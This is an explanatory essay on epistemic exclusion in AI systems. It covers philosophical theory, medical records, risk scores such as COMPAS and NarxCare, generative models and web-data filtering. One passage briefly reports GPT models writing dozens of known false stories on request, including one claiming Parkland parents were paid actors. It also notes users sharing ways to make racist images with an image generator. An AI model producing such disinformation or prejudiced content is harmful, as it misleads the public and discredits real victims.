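# Epistemic exclusion in AI systems: how dominant groups' data, categories and values are built in

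## What epistemic exclusion means and where it can enter an AI system

Epistemic exclusion means unjustifiably preventing people from producing, contesting or revising their community's shared knowledge. Feminist philosophers developed the idea while asking whose word counts as evidence and whose experience is reflected in the common language. It matters for AI because most current AI systems learn from material that people produced earlier, often for other purposes. Those people decided what to write down, which boxes to print on forms and which answers to treat as correct. Where their decisions left out someone's knowledge, a system that learns from the results will usually repeat the omission and affect many more people.

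*Conceptualizing Epistemic Oppression* (2014; shortened French version, *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique*, 2018), by the American philosopher Kristie Dotson, defines an epistemic exclusion as an unwarranted infringement of someone's epistemic agency. Epistemic agency is the ability to use shared epistemic resources persuasively within a community of knowers, in order to help produce knowledge and, if need be, revise those resources. The resources are the words, concepts, categories and standards of evidence that the community uses to understand things. For example, a patient with an unfamiliar pain needs a word for it and a doctor who believes what they say, and both must accept that a patient's report is a reason to investigate.

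Limiting someone's part in producing knowledge is epistemic exclusion only if the limit is unwarranted. A journal that rejects a paper because the arithmetic is wrong limits the writer's part in producing knowledge, but has a good reason to. A claim of exclusion therefore needs an argument that the institution should have accepted what someone told it, not just evidence that it didn't. Dotson also distinguishes exclusion from epistemic oppression, which is exclusion that persists.

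### Three orders of exclusion

Dotson sorts exclusions by the smallest change that could correct them, a method from Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch's work on organisational change. She illustrates it with Plato's cave, where chained prisoners sit in a row facing a wall and build a language from the shadows they see there. Each prisoner's place in the row affects what they can notice, an idea that standpoint theory develops much further.

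In a first-order exclusion, the shared resources are sound but people misapply them. The prisoners on the left get less belief than they deserve because the others hold an unfounded prejudice against them. The community already values credibility, so correcting this requires assigning it properly, not inventing anything new. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) calls this wrong testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility.

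On the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Dotson retold an example from the law professor Patricia Williams, who is Black. Williams went to buy a Christmas present in a Soho shop, and a worker looked her up and down and told her it was closed, though customers were plainly inside. The epistemic wrong came afterwards, when Williams described the incident as racism and her listeners kept proposing other explanations. They could fairly ask what else might explain a single refusal, but they routinely demanded more proof from her than from another witness, which was unfair. Speaking up again further reduced her credibility, while staying silent left her listeners with a mistaken idea of how common such incidents are.

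A second-order exclusion arises from a gap in the shared resources for interpreting experience. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, "hermeneutical" meaning to do with interpretation. *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024) recounts the usual example, sexual harassment before the term existed, when a woman who tried to complain had only phrases such as "harmless flirting". Believing her more readily would have helped only partly, because the shared vocabulary had no place for what she was reporting. The remedy is to extend that vocabulary. *The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey, 2014) adds that people may resist a new phrase because of older assumptions. For example, "marital rape" sounds like a contradiction to anyone who thinks marriage gives a husband unlimited sexual access to his wife.

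Some critics reply that there was no gap, because women often understood their situation well among themselves. Dotson accepts that a group may have its own words. On this account, the group is still excluded because it cannot make itself understood to people who lack those words, and they may be the ones who decide.

In third-order exclusion, the shared resources as a whole are unfit for what someone is trying to make known. In the cave, unseen people always bring the food from the right, so the prisoner at the far left is the only one who has never heard a voice on her left. She infers that the cave is larger than anyone supposes and can explain this clearly. The others would have to give up much of their picture of the world to accept it, so they call her mad or a liar. To correct this exclusion, they would have to believe her, learn new concepts, and notice the limits of their own system,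 then transform it or leave it.

Dotson argues that the first two orders of exclusion persist mostly because of power, since people whose word already counts have little reason to give up that advantage. The third order also persists because systems of knowledge are resilient, meaning that they can absorb a lot of disturbance without changing their structure. Resilience is useful, since nobody could learn anything within a framework that collapsed at every surprise, but it also makes a bad framework very hard to replace. Dotson admits that it is unclear what triggers third-order change. Bailey finds the account too cerebral and would add poetry, ritual and grief to the means of change. Only the first two orders have remedies that someone trying to repair an institution or a piece of software could write into a work plan.

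Catala pairs the third order with what Dotson calls contributory injustice, in which a marginalised group already has the concepts it needs but others keep using prejudiced ones.

The treatment of the patients who named Long COVID is a well-documented example, which Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, classes as contributory injustice. In February 2020, a joint report by the World Health Organization and China gave a median recovery time of about two weeks for mild COVID-19. Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, trace what came next. In March, people who had not recovered began comparing notes on social media. On 11 May, an all-patient team published a survey that listed more than 50 lingering symptoms and put the chance of full recovery by day 50 at under 20%. Perego first used the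 hashtag #LongCovid on 20 May. That same month, the WHO's technical lead on COVID-19 told a questioner that there was very little evidence of people suffering persistently. A journal article first confirmed a high rate of long-term symptoms on 9 July, reporting them in 87.4% of hospital patients sixty days after onset.

Callard and Perego both had the illness and helped create the term, so they are parties to the dispute, but the dates are on public record. Whether the label "contributory injustice" fits is less certain. Dotson's 2012 definition, which the online note *contributory injustice* reproduces, requires wilful ignorance, whereas Hardalupas also counts doctors who did not know. A survey of prolonged symptoms mostly attracts people who have them, so an official who hesitated over it in May 2020 may have had a decent reason. The case for the label is stronger with clinicians who attributed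 the symptoms to anxiety.

Medicine also adopted the new term within months and kept the rest of its framework, so the change looks more like an extension than a replacement. The same online note quotes the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus on a case where extension is not enough. An employer can fit maternity into the rules by treating it as a sort of disability leave, but the idea of a normal worker as someone who does not bear children remains unchanged.

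Dotson draws on Patricia Hill Collins's work on the suppression of Black feminist thought. Collins has cautioned against crediting Fricker with inventing these ideas, and *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* repeats her warning that doing so would wrong earlier scholar-activists.

### What makes a group dominant

Hardalupas points out that conceptual resources can be dominant because institutions have adopted them, even if they are not the most widely used, as when a major newspaper's style guide settles what counts as proper usage. Dotson's cave example could suggest that dominance depends on numbers, because it describes dominant resources as those that most of the prisoners share, but the number of users is the wrong test for institutions. Doctors' categories go into the medical record even though patients far outnumber doctors. In 2020, some patients took a *British Medical Journal* article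 to their appointments as evidence that their symptoms were real. Callard and Perego note that its author was a fellow sufferer who was also a professor of infectious diseases.

A dominant group is one whose epistemic resources institutions adopt as standard. This matters in AI because developers tend to start from whatever forms, codes and archives an institution already keeps.

### Unequal errors and missing diversity

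Epistemic exclusion is different from a model making more mistakes about one group than another, although people often treat them as the same thing. An invented example shows the difference and how the errors are measured. A clinic with 1,000 patients in each of two districts uses a model to flag people for an iron deficiency blood test.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient, flagged | 360 | 180 |
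| Deficient, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Not deficient, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Not deficient, not flagged | 480 | 740 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 40% in A (400 of 1,000 people) and 20% in B (200 of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, which is 20% in A (120 of 600) and 7.5% in B (60 of 800). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, which is 25% in both districts (120 of 480 in A and 60 of 240 in B). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which is 10% in both.

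So a healthy person in district A is more than twice as likely to get a needless blood test, even though a flag is equally reliable in both districts. Suppose the clinic asks every flagged patient about symptoms, lets the blood test overrule the model, and settled its definition of deficiency with patients from both districts. People in district A might still object to the extra tests, but the clinic has not excluded their knowledge.

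For the reverse case, imagine a hospital that built a recovery model in the spring of 2020 and recorded every mild case as recovered after two weeks. Its error rates might be identical for men and women, or for rich and poor, and might even be zero. A patient still in bed in week seven would count as a correct prediction, because an error rate compares the model's output with the recorded answer, which the patient disputes.

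Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) argue in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* that epistemic injustice can persist in a system that meets the standard tests of fairness between groups. Their example is a professional network that promotes good posts by men and by women at equal rates. Promoted posts attract attention, which leads to further promotion, so over many rounds authority may still become concentrated among a few people. Their conceptual argument and simulation establish that a system can pass these tests and still be epistemically unjust, but not how often this happens.

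Epistemic exclusion is also commonly confused with a lack of demographic diversity. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, distinguishes the lack of variety in academic philosophers' social identities from the lack of variety in the kinds of discourse they engage in. The same distinction applies to data. A maternity clinic that trains a model on its own patients' records, for its own use, has data only about women, but this does not wrong men. The makers of a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, however, can gather pictures of every skin tone and still assume that a picture is all a diagnosis needs. Hardalupas observes that photographs leave out texture and how the skin feels to the patient, whoever is photographed.

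### From data to appeal

People make a series of decisions when they build an AI system, and each one can leave out somebody's knowledge. Whether a model can itself wrong someone as a knower is a separate dispute. Long COVID is an example that involves most of these decisions.

Developers first collect data, which means deciding what to record and from whom. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) explains why Long COVID is often missing from American health records. Clinicians looked mainly for respiratory symptoms, many did not know the other forms the illness takes, and some may have mistaken those forms for mental health problems. Makers of language models, which learn from huge collections of text, also decide at this stage which text to keep, using a rule or classifier called a quality filter.

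Exclusion can also enter through the choice of categories, which determines what a record can state. According to *Coding long COVID*, the United States introduced a diagnosis code for Long COVID nearly two years after patients had begun to describe it. Until then, doctors had no specific code to enter for the condition, even when they fully believed the patient. The new code is also used unevenly. *Opportunities and Challenges* reports that patients given the code are more likely to be non-Hispanic White and to live in low-poverty areas than people with COVID-19 in general, possibly because of differences in access to care.

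A label is the answer attached to a training example, which the model learns to reproduce. It may come from an existing record or from an annotator, a person who supplies labels or compares a model's outputs. Either way, someone has decided whose judgement counts as correct. If developers label as ill only those patients who have the diagnosis code, the model learns to classify sick people without the code as healthy. Patients' own reports are another possible standard. Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, used them to check methods that identify Long COVID cases from health records.

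The target, the quantity that the model predicts, is closely tied to the label. Institutions often find it hard to measure what they care about, so they settle for a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. One American health system algorithm that Hardalupas discusses predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. A very ill person who had trouble getting treatment would cost little. Patients could have pointed this out if anyone had asked them how to recognize need.

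During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible across all the examples. The developers choose how to score a mismatch and how much weight each example gets. If all examples have equal weight, a pattern that appears in only a few has little influence, however well the people concerned understand it. Many language models go through a later stage called preference learning, which moves the model towards outputs that annotators, or another model following written principles, rate as better. At this stage, the developers choose whose preferences to use and which principles to write.

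At deployment, the institution using the model sets a threshold, the score above which it acts on a person's case, and decides what staff should do when the person's own account contradicts the score. It may give the person no chance to offer an account. Staff who are free to overrule a system sometimes fail to do so because of automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output over other evidence. In Britain's Post Office scandal, prosecutors wrongly pursued hundreds of post office workers for fraud based on faulty accounting software, even though the workers' own testimony contradicted it.

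The last decision is what a person may appeal and who has to answer. Where appeal procedures exist, many let people correct a mistaken entry, which is a first-order repair and often a valuable one. A patient whose illness has no code needs someone with the authority to add one. A patient who thinks that predicted cost is the wrong measure of need is objecting to the purpose of the system, which the clerk who handles corrections cannot change. Hardalupas uses the term "epistemic calcification" for the way a framework hardens once an institution has embedded it in its systems, so that each later change is harder than the last. By the time a patient complains, the categories may already be part of several databases, a training set and the habits of the staff.

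## Can a statistical model exclude people as knowers?

A doctor who dismisses a patient's account without good reason wrongs the patient as a knower. It is less obvious that a statistical model can do this, since it computes an output from patterns in past examples and has no opinions about people. Miragoli (2024) argues in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* that many learning systems contribute to wrongs of this sort because of how they learn, as well as because of their developers' prejudices.

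### Epistemic conformism

The argument has three premises:

- Learning systems handle information well if it resembles common patterns in their data, and badly if it does not.
- These systems control access to much of what people want to know, and to services they need.
- The ideas and vocabulary of minority groups are uncommon in the data.

If all three are true, the systems will tend to push minority perspectives aside.

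Miragoli calls the tendency in the first premise epistemic conformism: treating information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. Information is relevant in this narrow sense to the extent that the system is likely to interpret it correctly and respond adequately. For example, searching for the meaning of the Beatles' "Hey Jude" brings up better and more varied results than searching for the meaning of a Paolo Conte song. The comparison with human conformists is only an analogy, and Miragoli's argument does not require models to have attitudes.

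The premise about access covers search engines, recommendation systems and the programs that institutions use to judge who is creditworthy or credible. Miragoli accepts that these systems are not the only gatekeepers, though the alternatives help in some cases more than in others. Someone who gets poor search results can try a library or a friend, but an asylum seeker cannot take the same claim to a rival office.

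Conformism alone does not determine which groups a model disadvantages, because the rare opinions in a dataset might belong to neo-Nazis or to climate scientists. To reach a conclusion about minority groups, Miragoli adds that online text mostly expresses the outlook of dominant groups, citing surveys in which about two-thirds of American Reddit users are men, a similar share are aged 18 to 29, and few Wikipedia editors are women. This is a factual claim about particular sources, so it needs checking for each system, since a hospital's records may have quite different gaps from Reddit's.

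### Obstructed searches and rejected claims

Miragoli names two injuries that can result, one to people seeking knowledge and one to people offering it. The first, zetetic injustice, from a Greek word for inquiry, means unjustly obstructing someone's attempt to find something out. In the main example, a girl called Irina searches Google to understand her new feelings for other girls. Most of what she finds takes a heterosexual point of view, and further searches lead her back to the same material. Zetetic injustice refers to the obstruction of her search, whereas Fricker's hermeneutical injustice already covers her lack of concepts for her experience.

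Another example, adapted from Robin Wall Kimmerer's book *Braiding Sweetgrass*, makes the distinction clearer without involving computers. A botany student wants to test which of two Indigenous ways of harvesting sweetgrass is better for the plant. Her committee refuses because scientists believe harvesting damages the plant and her informants are pickers and basket-makers. Later research proves the committee wrong. On Miragoli's account, the committee would have wronged her even if the research had confirmed the consensus, because it had no good reason to stop her from investigating.

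Testimonial spurning occurs when ignorance of a speaker's situation unjustly deprives them of what their words entitled them to obtain. In Miragoli's example, Negasi, a young Black man from Ethiopia, applies for asylum in Germany with a true story and sufficient grounds, and an automated system rejects him. Asylum claims often depend on the applicant's own account, since there may be no other evidence of fear or trauma. Miragoli supposes that the system's training data contained a prejudice about Black people's honesty, and that the system cannot interpret how someone from another background describes what happened. The system processes Negasi's application as an application, but it does not have the effect it should have had. The case therefore does not quite fit Dotson's term "testimonial quieting", in which an audience fails to recognise a speaker as a knower and so does not take in what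 they are trying to say.

Irina and Negasi are invented. Miragoli cites reports that several governments have tried automated assessment of such claims, but the example cannot establish how often a system rejects a true account for this reason.

### When 5% of people need a different answer

Simple arithmetic shows how far conformism is built into statistical learning. Suppose 1,000 people ask a system the same question, and the right answer is A for 950 of them and B for the other 50.

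Suppose A is the right answer for 95% of people and B is the right answer for the other 5%. If nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups, always answering A is right 95% of the time. Answering B for a random 5% of people would lower accuracy to 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Training for accuracy therefore produces a system that always answers A, which is wrong for everyone in the minority.

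The system might also have a clue, such as a word that people in the minority tend to use. If all 50 of them used it and nobody else did, a system with enough examples could learn to give everyone the right answer. Most clues are less reliable. The table compares a strong clue, which 40 people in the minority and 19 in the majority use, with a weak one, which 40 in the minority and 95 in the majority use.

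| What the system has to go on | Majority answered correctly | Minority answered correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Strong clue | 931 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 97.1% |
| Weak clue, all errors count equally | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% |
| Weak clue, each minority error counts ten times | 855 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 89.5% |

With the strong clue, most people who use the word need B, so the most accurate rule is to answer B whenever the word appears. With the weak clue, most people who use the word still need A, so the most accurate rule is to answer A whether or not the word appears. Because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority, a clue changes the most accurate answer only if it is more than 19 times as common in the minority as in the majority. If the groups were the same size, any clue that was more common in one of them would be enough.

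Developers can lower that bar by giving errors on the minority more weight in training, as in the last row. Forty more people in the minority then get the right answer, and 95 in the majority get the wrong one. A buyer who compared the systems only on accuracy would still choose the one that fails the whole minority. A small training set is also a problem. A set of 200 people would include about ten from the minority, which is too few to learn the value of a clue reliably, especially if those ten need several different answers.

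So the premise is too strong to apply to learning systems in general. Training rewards correct predictions, and a rare word that reliably predicts the right answer can have a large effect on the output. But training for average accuracy will sacrifice accuracy for the minority when the input contains no adequate clue or when there are few minority examples. People can often change those conditions by asking another question, collecting more data or altering the weights.

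Miragoli anticipates part of this reply, arguing that high overall accuracy is no defence because how common something is should not affect whether it counts as relevant. On this view, better data would ease the problem without removing the flaw in the design. Miragoli is right about accuracy, as the table shows, but goes too far about relevance. If a librarian knows only a reader's question, what most readers mean by it is a reasonable first guess. A good librarian would then check, or bring two books. Similarly, a search engine can list both answers, and a chatbot can ask which one the person needs. The case for calling the result exclusion is much stronger when an institution acts on the guess and gives the person no way to correct it.

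### A model is not a hearer

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer. A model does not listen to anyone or hold a prejudice, so it does not seem to fit that description.

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, reply by looking at the people who use the output. They imagine a university dean deciding whether to make a counter-offer to an art historian who may leave. Commercial software reports her departure would not affect the university's reputation. Her department head insists it would be a serious loss, but the dean believes the software. Such software typically relies on citation counts, which matter little in art history, and often misses exhibition catalogues, which matter a good deal. The mistake would be obvious if the dean had trusted an outside consultant with a checklist and no knowledge of the field over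 the department head.

Symons and Alvarado concede that the head of department would have no complaint if the software were the better judge. The head is wronged only if the dean has no good reason to rank the software's judgment higher.

Symons and Alvarado also discuss a real prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, whose record in a New York prison was a model of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. By comparing his answers and score with those of other inmates, Rodriguez identified one question that seemed to have raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a reassessment, but nothing changed. The company treated the weight of each question as a trade secret, so neither man could prove that the question had raised the score. Symons and Alvarado argue that Rodriguez suffered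 a hermeneutical injustice because he could not find out what had been done to him. The authorities also trusted the score over a supervisor who knew the prisoner. This harmed the supervisor's standing as a witness, though they do not consider that harm unjust.

This answers the worry about hearers better than the worry about prejudice, because nobody in the university example is biased against heads of department as a group. Symons and Alvarado still count a subordinate position in an institution as enough, which stretches Fricker's definition. Dotson's broader notion of exclusion fits the example more easily, because it depends only on whether the institution had a good reason to limit someone's part in producing knowledge.

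A medical example has higher stakes. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) examines NarxCare, a commercial program that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids from prescription records and other data. A woman called Kathryn went to hospital with severe pain from endometriosis and received opioids. A few days later, the hospital discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She had not known that she had a risk score, and eventually learned that it was very high.

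According to Pozzi, the program treats long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, and having many prescribers, as signs of "doctor shopping" for drugs. But people in rural areas travel further, and people with serious illnesses see more specialists. A patient could easily explain either, but this helps only if someone asks and the answer can affect the decision. A doctor may fairly want more than the patient's word before prescribing an addictive drug. That justifies asking further questions, but it hardly justifies basing the decision on an unexplained score alone.

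The company says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. Pozzi answers that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a flagged patient risks being labelled an overprescriber and even losing their licence. A doctor might therefore believe the patient completely and still refuse to prescribe. This may be why the case is a poor fit for testimonial injustice, which Pozzi sets aside in favour of hermeneutical injustice.

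Pozzi sets three conditions for that diagnosis. First, the system must have an unwarranted privilege in setting the meaning of concepts, such as what counts as a high risk of misuse, because people cannot intervene. Second, this must hinder understanding and communication between doctors and patients. Pozzi calls the combination of these two conditions "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Third, this combination must leave people, especially those in already marginalised groups, considerably worse off.

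Later evidence changes part of Pozzi's account, which attributes the opacity of medical learning systems partly to a complexity that no human mind can follow. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, report that in September 2023 the company disclosed a basic logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The factors they list are opioid doses and counts of prescribers and pharmacies, but not criminal history or past sexual abuse, which Pozzi had named based on earlier research. Doctors could easily learn to read such a model. The main obstacle to checking it is commercial secrecy, which a regulator or a purchasing state could end.

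Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the score, which more than 20 states now use, from the company's published description. Between 1% and 32% of the people their versions flagged had the outcome (a measure called precision), compared with the 75% that the company reports. This comparison is too rough to show that the company's figure is false, because the company trained its model on overdose deaths, while the researchers had to use different groups of patients and other outcomes, such as starting medication for opioid addiction. But the results do show that the public description gives a doctor little basis for ranking the score above a patient's account.

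### Ordinary unfairness and unequal power

Kathryn lost her treatment and Rodriguez was denied parole. Everyone already agrees that it is unfair to deny people such things without good reason, so a reader may ask what describing these cases in terms of knowledge adds.

Symons and Alvarado separate the two wrongs with an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris, a Black pupil at a mostly white school, gets extra help from a teacher who wrongly assumes that he is less capable and comes from a broken home. She applies for a scholarship for him that is meant for children of single parents who rent. When he tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house, she doesn't believe him and answers, "Sure you do." The example shows that a person can lose credibility even while receiving more than his share of attention and perhaps money.

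The example shows that the wrongs are distinct, but not that the distinction is always useful. It is of little use for testimonial spurning, which Miragoli defines by the result that the speaker fails to obtain. If the system had granted Negasi asylum because of a quota, without giving his story any weight, then by that definition nobody would have spurned him. The distinction is more useful for zetetic injustice, since the sweetgrass student has a complaint whatever her research would have found. In Kathryn's case, it also affects the remedy. Raising the score at which doctors refuse opioids would spare some patients, but the next person the program wrongly flagged would still have no way to explain.

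Another way to dismiss the idea of epistemic exclusion is to say that it is just a symptom of unequal power. Dotson accepts this for the first two orders of exclusion but not for the third. Taylor Rogers, in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, argues that none of the three reduces to power. When Patricia Williams wrote for a law review about the Soho shop incident, which listeners had kept explaining away, the editors cut every mention of her race, citing a policy against describing people's physical appearance. She eventually changed their minds, but to agree with her they had to question their own idea of what was relevant. More power for Black writers might have made that easier, but someone would still have had to question that idea.

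Rogers extends the point to ordinary disbelief. A community's shared concepts include its prejudices, so a listener cannot give fair credit simply by applying those concepts more carefully. Dotson had foreseen the objection that all three orders involve resistant systems of knowledge, and called it more a shift of terms than an objection. She still considers it useful to separate the orders because doing so suggests different repairs. Rogers and Dotson hold similar views on that practical question.

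The political example in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* is weaker. After Barack Obama's election, many white Americans concluded that their country had left racism behind, which gave them a new reason to disbelieve people who reported it. One could object that electing a single president redistributes very little power. Rogers replies that superficial changes will keep looking substantial until people examine their assumptions. That may be true, but it doesn't show what a thorough redistribution of power would achieve.

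The arithmetic of the two groups supports a modest version of the claim. If the minority of 50 took over the system, it would still give them the wrong answer until someone worked out what distinguished their cases and collected enough examples. They could order that work, but being in control would not be enough for them to know what to look for, though they might be much better placed to find out.

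### Generative models

Search engines and risk scores select or rate things. Generative models, which produce new text and images, can also produce statements that people take as testimony. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes four ways this can wrong people as knowers.

Two of these injustices concern credibility. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced falsehoods from its training data. In January 2023 the company NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 known false stories, and it wrote 80. That March, GPT-4 wrote all 100. One story claimed that bereaved parents from the 2018 Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simulation, and both models are long out of date, so the results don't show how current systems behave. In manipulative testimonial injustice, a person deliberately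 uses a model to discredit others, as when users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Here the users hold the prejudice, so the objection that machines have no attitudes does not apply.

The other two concern interpretation. Generative hermeneutical ignorance means that a model misrepresents people because it lacks cultural context. A blogger noticed that the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American grin in group selfies set in different periods of history. It also put smiling Aztecs next to smiling Spanish conquistadors. Generative hermeneutical access injustice means unequal access to information. In a 2023 study that Kay and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when researchers asked in Arabic than in Hebrew.

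The airstrike case is the reverse of the problem of the 5%. The language of the question was enough to tell the two groups apart, but both needed the same answer. Better clues about who was asking would not have helped, and might have made things worse.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, arranges these proposals in a single scheme. It classifies testimonial spurning and the two credibility problems as kinds of testimonial injustice and puts zetetic injustice in its own category. Mollema also adds a third kind of injustice to the two that concern interpretation. This is generative hermeneutical erasure, the gradual loss of a culture's distinctive concepts as people rely on systems that do not use them. The main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, who have concepts with no direct Western equivalent, such as *okra*, that which gives life to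 the body. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and none of the answers used Akan concepts.

Mollema grants that such models can define the Akan words, and does not think that they should answer in Akan terms by default. The complaint is about how they answer when the user doesn't specify a tradition. This is the same situation as the 5% with no clue in the input, and a user who mentions Akan thought supplies that clue. The prediction that Ghanaians who don't mention it will slowly lose the concepts is about many years of use, so four questions to a chatbot cannot test it. Mollema also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek refusing to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, but this looks more like political censorship than an effect of rare data.

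One objection is that cultures overlap. For example, people everywhere take an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that shared knowledge is safe because it is common in the data, so the losses will fall on whatever is unique to a small culture. This is plausible for a model's default answers, but the unique material may still be recoverable when someone asks for it.

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue more broadly that generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default for everyone. They argue that training blends sources so thoroughly that nobody can later remove the majority's influence, and that developers' methods for correcting a model's behaviour change its output but leave that influence in place. They also strengthen the point about gatekeeping by arguing that a minority school can choose the books in its library but cannot build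 its own large model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most small cultures have produced.

Abiri and Towfigh describe several technical projects that make this outcome look less inevitable. Feng and colleagues connect a general model to a set of smaller models, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community, to keep the communities' perspectives separate. Madaan and colleagues have reviewers from underrepresented language communities check training examples for cultural detail. Abiri and Towfigh don't call any of these projects a finished solution. They want the law to regulate how developers choose data and train models, since most existing rules apply only to what a system does once it is in use.

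## Missing from the data: what is never collected and what is filtered out

People's knowledge can shape a model only if some record of it reaches the training data. Sometimes nobody has written it down in a form that developers collect, or developers collect it and a filter then removes it. Some knowledge arrives only in distorted form, such as other people's imitations of how a group talks. Institutions also keep many records about some groups whose members have no say in what those records contain.

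Welfare claimants have many records kept about them but little say over the data. A benefits office may hold years of a claimant's addresses, earnings and missed appointments, with nowhere to note why they missed one. Collecting more of the same data would not capture the reason. People who write online also have little say. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many of them supply training text without consenting or even knowing.

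In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of missing data, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. About 80% of the people in one standard set of test photographs were lighter-skinned, and 86% in another, so a program could score well while misclassifying many darker-skinned women. The companies soon released versions that made far fewer of these errors. Adding more varied photographs can largely fix this kind of gap. With language models, developers have often already collected the missing material but use software that filters it out.

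### From web page to training text

Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers extract the text and run it through a series of filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied some standard filters to a random sample of the archive. The first three rows of the table each show one filter applied alone, and the last two show complete filtering recipes.

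| Filter | What it keeps | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| English identifier | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule | Pages that use words such as "the" and "with" at least twice | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb recipe | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a quality classifier favours | 2.1% |

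Much of the discarded text is spam, duplicates or writing in another language, and leaving it out of an English collection wrongs nobody. But every stage can remove a language or dialect that the developers meant to keep or never thought about.

In **language identification**, an early step, a program guesses the language of each page, and the developers keep the languages they want. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but according to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026), commercial identifiers reliably recognise only a few hundred in writing. Part of the difficulty is that the evidence for a rare language has to outweigh how much more common the majority language is. Suppose 40% of all texts are in English and one in a million is in a rare language. If a sentence fits the rare language a hundred times better than it fits English,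 English is still 4,000 times more likely, because it started with an advantage of 400,000 to 1.

Developers can tell a language identification program to treat a rare language as more common, but it will then mislabel many pages in other languages as that language. Dent and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a program correctly identifies 9,900 of the 10,000 pages in a rare language. It mislabels only 0.01% of other pages as that language, but in a crawl of 100 billion pages, that amounts to 10 million errors.

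Some languages are not on the identifier's list. A few thousand people speak Louisiana Creole, and a movement to revive it is active on Facebook and Discord. When Dent and colleagues typed a Creole sentence into Google Translate, it identified the language as Bambara, which is spoken in West Africa. A user can override this and choose Haitian Creole, but Louisiana Creole is not an option. *AfroScope* (2026) explains that text in an unsupported language either disappears from a training collection or is filed under a supported language.

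Even for the languages they support, language identification programs do worse on real web pages than developers' usual tests suggest. *CommonLID* (2026), by Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, tested eight of these programs on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labelled by native speakers. Scores, out of 100, fall when a program misses text in a language or wrongly assigns text to it. GlotLID had the best overall score, 60.4, compared with 94.2 on a widely used set of clean, professionally translated sentences, though the two tests cover different languages. For many smaller languages, most of the available training text is religious, so a program may have learned to identify a language mainly from the Bible.

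The project also ran into the problem it was trying to measure. The organisers needed existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers to label, and some volunteers had little to do because the identifiers found few pages in their language.

Someone who knows a language can often easily fix the **formatting rules** used to filter its text. English filters commonly reject pages where too few lines end in punctuation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) dropped that requirement for Arabic because informal Arabic web text often lacks closing punctuation. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection, adapts its punctuation threshold to each language but keeps other thresholds fixed, such as a minimum of 50 words. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai collection, found that three language identifiers failed on Thai, so it kept documents in which at least half the characters were Thai.

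**Blocklists and toxicity filters** are meant to remove abuse and pornography. A blocklist discards any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the blocklist used for C4, a widely used collection of English web text, disproportionately removed African American writing. A toxicity filter is a classifier that learns from examples people have labelled as abusive or harmless, so it can learn their mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

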